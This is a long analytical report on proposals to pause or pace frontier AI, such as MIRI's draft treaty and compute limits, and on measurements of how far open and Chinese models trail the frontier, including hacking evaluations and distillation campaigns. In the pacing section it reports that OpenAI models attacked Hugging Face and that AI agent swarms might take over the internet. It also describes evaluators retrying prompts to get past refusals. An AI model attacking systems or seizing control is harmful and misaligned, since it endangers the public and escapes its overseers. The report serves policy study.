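A company can slow down without anyone's permission, but its rivals may then overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer a general slowdown but none can risk going first. Companies have therefore taken small steps. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

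Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 letter had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

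A national pause would bind every company in a country but no one abroad. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that if China insisted on racing anyway, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

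A treaty could bind both countries. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Amodei ranks the possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, shared safety tests, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the overall rate of progress. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

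Governments have taken only first steps. In September the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI (Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). That month President Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord did not include a pause, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

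### What the most detailed draft would ban

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a full draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article I bars parties from building superintelligence and requires them to help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the treaty from building it. Only parties may own the chips that could lead to it. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later.

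MIRI explains that the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². The limit is strict, since GPT-4 took more than ten times as many operations in 2023. People could still use today's safe applications. The parties would not have to trust each other, because inspectors would track where AI chips are and how they are used.

This plan assumes that only a few actors can train a frontier model, that they need data centres too large to hide, and that both conditions will last as long as the pause. The first condition is largely true today, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute.

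A blog post called *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder limit, a cap on how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Inspectors could check this more easily than what each chip is doing. But chips and algorithms keep getting more efficient, so the cap would slow progress without stopping it.

### How long secrecy would take to succeed

The second and third assumptions weaken with time. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips running at full speed for four months would perform about 10²⁵ operations. If a forbidden system takes 10²⁸, the secret project has a thousandth of the compute it needs. By the formula for a follower's wait, it could succeed with the same chips after 6.3 years if efficiency triples each year, or after 3 years if efficiency grows tenfold each year.

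A treaty can lengthen this period by reducing the compute that people can hide or by slowing the gains in efficiency.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Wait if the project has 1/1,000 of the compute | Wait if better inspections cut that to 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 years | 4 years |
| 4-fold | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 17 years | 23 years |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, finding 90% of the hidden chips adds about two years to a pause. Slowing those gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year adds more than ten. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it, Article VIII of the draft would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or would make cheating harder to detect. A ban on large training runs might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers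 could no longer test their ideas at full scale, but nobody knows by how much.

A research ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on data centres, because a small team with a few chips can develop a better training method. Aaron Scher of MIRI acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (2025) that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. They would have to examine many scientists' work closely, the kind of intrusion that Kapoor and Narayanan fear. The ban would also deprive ordinary users of some benefits, because the research that makes superintelligence cheaper to train often makes a hospital's software cheaper too.

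The parties could instead keep lowering the compute limit, and MIRI's draft gives an executive council the power to change the terms. To keep pace with threefold gains a year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. With tenfold gains a year, it would have to fall to 10²⁰ after four. One commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds calculated that a single H100 performs 10²⁰ operations in 27 hours, and thought a limit that low would be very impractical to enforce. Inspectors would have to watch everyone who had even one good chip, as in Toner's uranium comparison.

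MIRI's treaty can therefore delay superintelligence for years, perhaps for more than a decade if its research ban works, but not indefinitely. That may be enough for people who want time to solve a problem, but not for anyone who thinks humanity should never build superintelligence.

### Whether a rival would take the lead

The usual objection to a one-sided pause is that it hands the lead to China. If Chinese developers are four months behind and keep their current pace, they catch up after four months and are eight months ahead by the end of a year-long pause.

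This calculation assumes that they can advance without copying American models. If they depend on copying, they can catch up with the last model released before the pause, but they would then stay at that level until their own compute and algorithms were good enough to go further. The length of this delay depends on how far behind they would be without copying. At fourfold yearly gains, a developer with a third of the leader's compute would be about 10 months behind, and one with an eleventh would be about 21 months behind.

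| Chinese developers' situation | When they pass the paused American models | Position after a 12-month pause | Position after a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months behind, without copying | 4 months | 8 months ahead | 20 months ahead |
| 4 months behind, but 10 without copying | 10 months | 2 months ahead | 14 months ahead |
| 4 months behind, but 21 without copying | 21 months | Level | 3 months ahead |

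So with the same four-month lag, a year's pause can set the United States back a lot or fairly little. Even in the last case, though, the United States gives up its lead. The table may also understate what followers can do, because a copied model can help them with their own research. But they would progress more slowly if they also relied on ideas from American laboratories. Nobody has seen what followers do when the leader stops, because no leader has stopped for long.

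Anyone who attributes the short lag mainly to distillation, as Anthropic does, should therefore worry less about a one-sided pause than someone who thinks Chinese developers could keep up without it. Amodei still says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers the objection by saying that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He wants to combine a slower pace with tighter export controls.

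The wait he wants the law to require could quickly use up America's advantage. If American companies produced a new generation of models every six months and the wait delayed each one by 60 to 90 days, a Chinese developer that was four months behind and kept its present pace would catch up within two generations. The delay might be shorter than the wait itself, since the wait applies only to using a model to improve its successor. But the year or two of extra time that Amodei hopes for is longer than most estimates of the American lead. If export controls produced the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic predicts, the United States could use most of that time for safety research.

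Lifland thinks even that would be too little. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. That could be right if both governments believe that racing endangers them and that they could detect cheating, but a government that doubts either still has a reason to race.

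China would also have to accept the position a treaty froze it in. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development to get a mutual deal. A short lag makes it easier for China to accept a treaty, because it would give up less by stopping a few months behind than by stopping two years behind. But a short lag also makes it riskier for the United States to stop alone.

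### Stored-up chips and ideas

Another objection is that progress would continue during a pause without showing up in new models. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, so the first company to resume training could jump far beyond any earlier model. If efficiency triples every year and chips do 1.4 times as much per dollar each year, the same budget would buy about 74 times as much effective compute after three years. Without a pause, developers would have built the intermediate models and could have learned from each one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. He finds pacing more promising, because governments could adjust the speed to their security and resilience, but complains that nobody has defined how it would work.

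A treaty like MIRI's would reduce the jump by restricting research and controlling chips. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year and nobody could use better chips, three years of waiting would multiply effective compute by about 3.4 instead of 74. The parties could also raise the limit in small steps and test new models at each step. But this works only if the treaty ends in an orderly way. If one country suddenly left, it could use everything it had stored, and the others would have a strong reason to do the same.

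The size of the jump also matters less if researchers learn how to control stronger models during the pause. Amodei thinks they could now learn this, and calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight.

Abilities that already exist would keep spreading during a pause on frontier training. If training efficiency tripled each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would fall below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in about two years, and a small developer could then train it legally. Defenders would still have to prepare for that ability, but they could do so without new ones arriving every few months.

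## How far open and Chinese models lag behind the frontier

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones, but some published figures are under two months and others over a year. These figures differ mainly because researchers use different tests and measure the lag from different starting dates. The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese since 2025, so estimates for China and for open models are usually close.

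### From many tests to one scale

A single test cannot track progress for long, because strong models eventually all score close to 100%. Researchers therefore use item response theory, a method from the design of school exams, to combine the results of many tests. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from which students got which questions right.

CAISI (2026) explained its version in an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

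*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI scales the scores so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore have odds of about 14 to 1 and succeed 93% of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks and also estimates how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with ability. GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

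Researchers measure an open model's lag by finding when closed models first reached its score. Closed models' scores jump with each release, so the open model's score usually falls between those of two closed models. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months before it, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months before it. Either figure is a reasonable estimate of its lag.

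Scores are also uncertain, so researchers have to decide what counts as catching up. In May 2026, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This generous rule produced Epoch's headline figure, an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raised the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

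### What the measurements found

Epoch AI's first estimate with this index, in October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, though the data were compatible with anything from about one month to just over five. The lag varied widely over that period. An open model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The May 2026 estimate of four months used a different calculation, which compared the best open and closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May.

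CAISI's estimates of the lag are longer. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026, and GLM-5.2 about six months behind that summer. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. It measured how long after a closed model an open one first reached each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see.

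The most recent series, by Raschka, uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *AI Trends* describes the index as another item response theory estimate. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by one day every day until a better open model appears.

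Figures quoted at a launch therefore show the lag at its shortest. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and the weights for K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no other open model had overtaken K3 in between, the lag would have grown to 195 days before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. Epoch's daily average includes the days between releases, which partly explains why it is longer than most launch-day figures.

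For hacking, the most detailed study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and eight usually needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched, at every level of difficulty, closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

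AISI also ran the models in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

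That July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% for partial progress, but this makes it look closer to an effective attacker than it was, because it never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

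The institutes did not use K3's results to estimate a lag in months. Their findings fit Amodei's May estimate that China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous hacking abilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

Epoch keeps a separate index for hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, it combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), a lag of six to seven months. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

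| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models since 2023, general index | 3.5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January, general index | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public ones, 8–10 on private ones |
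| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months on narrow tasks, nearly 7 in a simulated network |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, estimated general index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

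### How four months and twelve months can both be right

All the figures in the table are backward lags. The forward lag, the time open models will need to match today's best closed model, is longer if closed models are improving faster than open ones.

Suppose the leader's score rises by *r*ₗ points a year and the follower's by *r*ᶠ. If the backward lag is *b*, the follower is *b* × *r*ₗ points behind. At its own speed it needs

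*f* = *b* × *r*ₗ / *r*ᶠ

to reach the leader's present score. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year in mid-2026 and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, a backward lag of six months means a forward lag of eleven.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 could correctly be described as a little over four months behind, counting back to GPT-5.4 Pro. That figure measures how old K3's abilities were. The same data gives a longer gap when used to forecast how long Chinese models would take to match Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had given to selected partners on 7 April. scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese scores and expected it to reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, eleven months after that release. The gap is about twelve months if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's own staff began using a version of the model.

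The eleven-month forecast was probably too long. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 by 4 November, and scaling01 had put Fable 5 only about a point below Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro passed both, Chinese developers needed about seven months. This comparison mixes two indexes, so it is only suggestive, but it shows how easily one strong release can make a forecast wrong.

Past forward lags can't replace a forecast either, because researchers can measure them only for capability levels that open models have already reached. This leaves out the levels that are taking longest to match. *How far behind are open models* avoids this problem by dating each lag to when the open model caught up, so its estimates are backward-looking.

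### Why the estimates differ

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the frontier depends on the tests used. It was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report and eight months behind on CAISI's. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's technical paper put the model three to six months behind, a longer lag than the company's chosen benchmarks suggested.

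Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. Epoch thinks makers of open models do this more aggressively, which would make the lag look too short on public tests. Private tests can make the lag look too long, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. But bad hosting cannot easily explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

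Short tasks probably also make the lag look smaller than it is. GLM-5.2 was further behind in AISI's simulated network than on the narrow tasks, and the same may be true of office work. Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, which the best closed models did well.

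If a closed model refuses to write an exploit, it scores below its real ability and the lag looks shorter than it is, so CAISI tested American models with the filters around them switched off. Open models refuse too, which would make the lag look longer, but AISI found that retrying a few times got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals. Tests without filters are the right way to compare ability. But most criminals cannot get an unfiltered version of a closed model, so the best hacking tool available to them may be an open model that scores lower in these tests.

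Testers usually give each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money, which overstates the lag for someone with a fixed budget and a cheap open model. At the developers' advertised prices, one run through AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Spending more on tokens can greatly improve the results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study in which GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

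Repeated attempts can also make up for low reliability. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, a failed attempt may alert the victim.

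The lag also depends on which follower is measured. On 3 December 2026, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A policy that removed Chinese models from the American market would leave users there with the longer lag. Measuring only open models overstates China's lag if a Chinese company has a better closed model.

The measured lag is too short because it leaves out models that companies have not released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after its staff began using Mythos Preview. Chinese companies also release models some time after finishing them, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend about a month longer on safety tests.

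*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software flaws, measures delays from the first system to reach a given level, whether or not that system was public. Publicly available systems followed within seven months, or nine at an expert standard of accuracy. Open-weight models could find and confirm flaws at that level within 10 months, or 14 at the expert standard. These figures are upper limits, but they suggest that much of the open-weight delay came before the public could use any such system.

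### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest case that the lag is shrinking. Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they divide the history of language models into three eras and test each era's models on benchmarks from that time. For each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model. Open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the early era of scaling, until July 2024. They matched o1-preview, the first reasoning model, after 8.5 months, and Opus 4.5, which opened the current era of AI agents, after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

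Three cases are weak evidence for such a trend, and two of them depend on debatable choices. *How far behind are open models* found that DeepSeek's R1 had already matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months, which would mean the lag hasn't shortened since. In the current era, open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Matching the first model of an era also doesn't mean matching the frontier, because closed models have improved in the meantime.

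AISI has better evidence that the lag in hacking has narrowed. Its internal tests found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. In July 2026, it put the lag at four to seven months. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps it had seen. Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, but it used different tests from AISI, so its figure does not show that the lag grew after July.

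Most evidence suggests that the lag in general ability has not shrunk since early 2025. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. Raschka's launch-day figures show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

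Projections of the lag can also depend on the index. When scaling01 extended the trends on Artificial Analysis's main index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the result was that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI they never would. Overall, the lag seems to have shrunk a great deal between 2023 and early 2025 and stayed at several months since then.

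### What small actors can do with an open model

These lags end when a model is published, which may be well before a small group can use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the release-date lag from the time a particular attacker or defender needs to get an adequate substitute, and from the time to carry out an attack or install a defence. A criminal group that already has a stolen account for a closed model need not wait for an open one. A hospital may need months to get approval to use a model that anyone can download today.

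Building a strong model remains far beyond most small groups. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which was among the best open models in early 2026. That would take a thousand H100 chips about 67 days at full speed, and a real project would take longer and need more computing for experiments. The group would also need training data and expertise. A group that downloads the finished weights avoids nearly all of this.

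Running the largest models privately is still expensive. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. Most small users would instead pay a hosting company, which is affordable, since a long attack costs between one and fifty dollars by AISI's figures. But the company could notice the attack and close the account, so an attacker who wants to avoid that risk needs a model small enough to run on their own machine.

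In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A copy of Epoch's text on the Longterm Wiki puts the lag at 6 to 12 months, for models of up to about 40 billion parameters on a gaming card that cost under $2,500. Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

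Epoch's scores allow a rough update for 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, within that size limit. Its ECI score of 144.9 is about the same as the 144.6 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached at the frontier eleven months earlier. That lag is near the top of the 2025 range, but Qwen's score is uncertain by several points. Epoch also tested a version hosted by Alibaba, while a user might have to compress the model to fit it on a gaming card, which could make it slightly worse.

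Kimi K2.5, released a month before Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 148.2. At 14 points a year, the best open model was therefore about three months of progress ahead of one that might fit on a gaming card. A small group that rents computing power only has to wait for the best open models to reach a given capability, while one that runs everything at home has to wait longer.

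## How followers catch up

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If training methods become four times as efficient each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 20 months behind. Yet most measurements put the best Chinese and open-weight models three to eight months behind. Whether export controls could lengthen that lag depends on why it is so much shorter than 20 months.

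Anson Ho points out in the Epoch essay that a new method closes the compute gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. But faster progress for everyone does shorten the lag in months. Followers make up a tenfold gap in 12 months if efficiency grows tenfold a year, and in six months if it grows a hundredfold a year.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), including Amodei's guess, imply that efficiency grows three- to fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a four- to fivefold gain, with margins of error from no gain to tenfold. It measured how much extra compute helps within one family of models and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods.

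Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies rarely disclose their training compute and some studies assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. Most estimates also leave out much of post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason.

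The compute needed to repeat a known result may fall faster than this. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given test score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median decline across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. A follower already knows that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader got it, and can train on the outputs of models that have the ability.

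These figures are very noisy, with yearly gains at individual score levels ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. Commenters on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* objected that developers may have tuned later models to the tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was a 20-fold gain, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

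MIRI's estimate includes distilled models, which learned from other models, so it cannot show that followers catch up through better engineering alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left out distilled models and found a much lower rate, though it also used different data and methods.

Small developers may benefit less from new methods than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, accounted for 88% of the gains the study reconstructed. If this pattern continues, a follower with a tenth of the compute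 gets less from each discovery and takes longer to catch up than the simple formula implies.

That conclusion rests on a long extrapolation, from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to training runs of 10²³. Epoch thinks that scale matters, but that much of the progress also comes from better training data, since models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Followers can get better data without a large cluster, by paying experts or collecting a stronger model's answers.

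### Published methods and moving staff

Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies had their own. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed account of its training. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, this made the approach available to developers worldwide.

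Knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough for followers to catch up. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first had done it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information.

Chinese laboratories also build on each other's published work. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as an advantage over Silicon Valley, where secrets travel mainly through friends who work at different companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that, below the frontier, shared advances contribute as much to efficiency as companies' private techniques. American companies could therefore slow followers somewhat by publishing less, but they can't withdraw what is already public or stop Chinese companies from sharing.

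Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but this probably helps the leaders more than the followers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there.

Companies that copy ideas still need compute. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Ho adds that a follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train an equivalent. A company that matches a rival after four months was therefore probably already working on similar ideas, which is evidence of its own skill.

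### Training on a rival's answers

The answers a developer collects for distillation are more useful if they include the reasoning behind them, so American companies now hide or summarise their models' reasoning. Distillation usually gives the new model a starting point. The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks.

Anthropic forbids competitors to distil Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much larger counts.

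| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million |

Not every exchange produced a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research, including work on training environments and model design, so without access it would lose a research tool as well as a source of data.

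OpenAI reported a separate distillation campaign that began in early July and linked part of it to Moonshot. However, Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "core" of their AI development.

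Some of the agencies' details are hard to accept. They said Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 had been public for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3, and Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on it (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). The agencies also listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The evidence that distillation happens on a large scale is strong, but these errors make the agencies a poor guide to how much distillation contributed to any particular model.

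### How much distillation adds

Ho examined the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 80%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%. The savings in compute also varied by subject, from enormous on one set of mathematics problems to only severalfold on graduate-level science questions. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that across a broad range of abilities distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it.

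Lambert, who builds open models, is more sceptical. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response in Interconnects to Anthropic's February report, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That much data could meaningfully improve a model, since his team used 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training, but he did not think it was crucial. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

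DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times as high. If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, Alibaba's campaign would have produced 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though much of that may never have been used for training. So the small quantities of early 2026 are no longer a good reason to dismiss distillation.

Lambert's other argument still holds. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a teacher model's answers can't replace them, and generating these attempts takes most of the computing power. He expects distillation to matter less as developers put more effort into this stage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, adds that Chinese companies distil mainly because it is cheaper than paying people to write the data, and that China has plenty of experts who could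 write it.

Imitation may also work badly on long tasks, where small mistakes accumulate, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). That would fit AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind in a long simulated attack than on narrow hacking tasks, though other explanations are possible.

Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. But it did not publish the size of the gains, and it has a commercial interest in the question.

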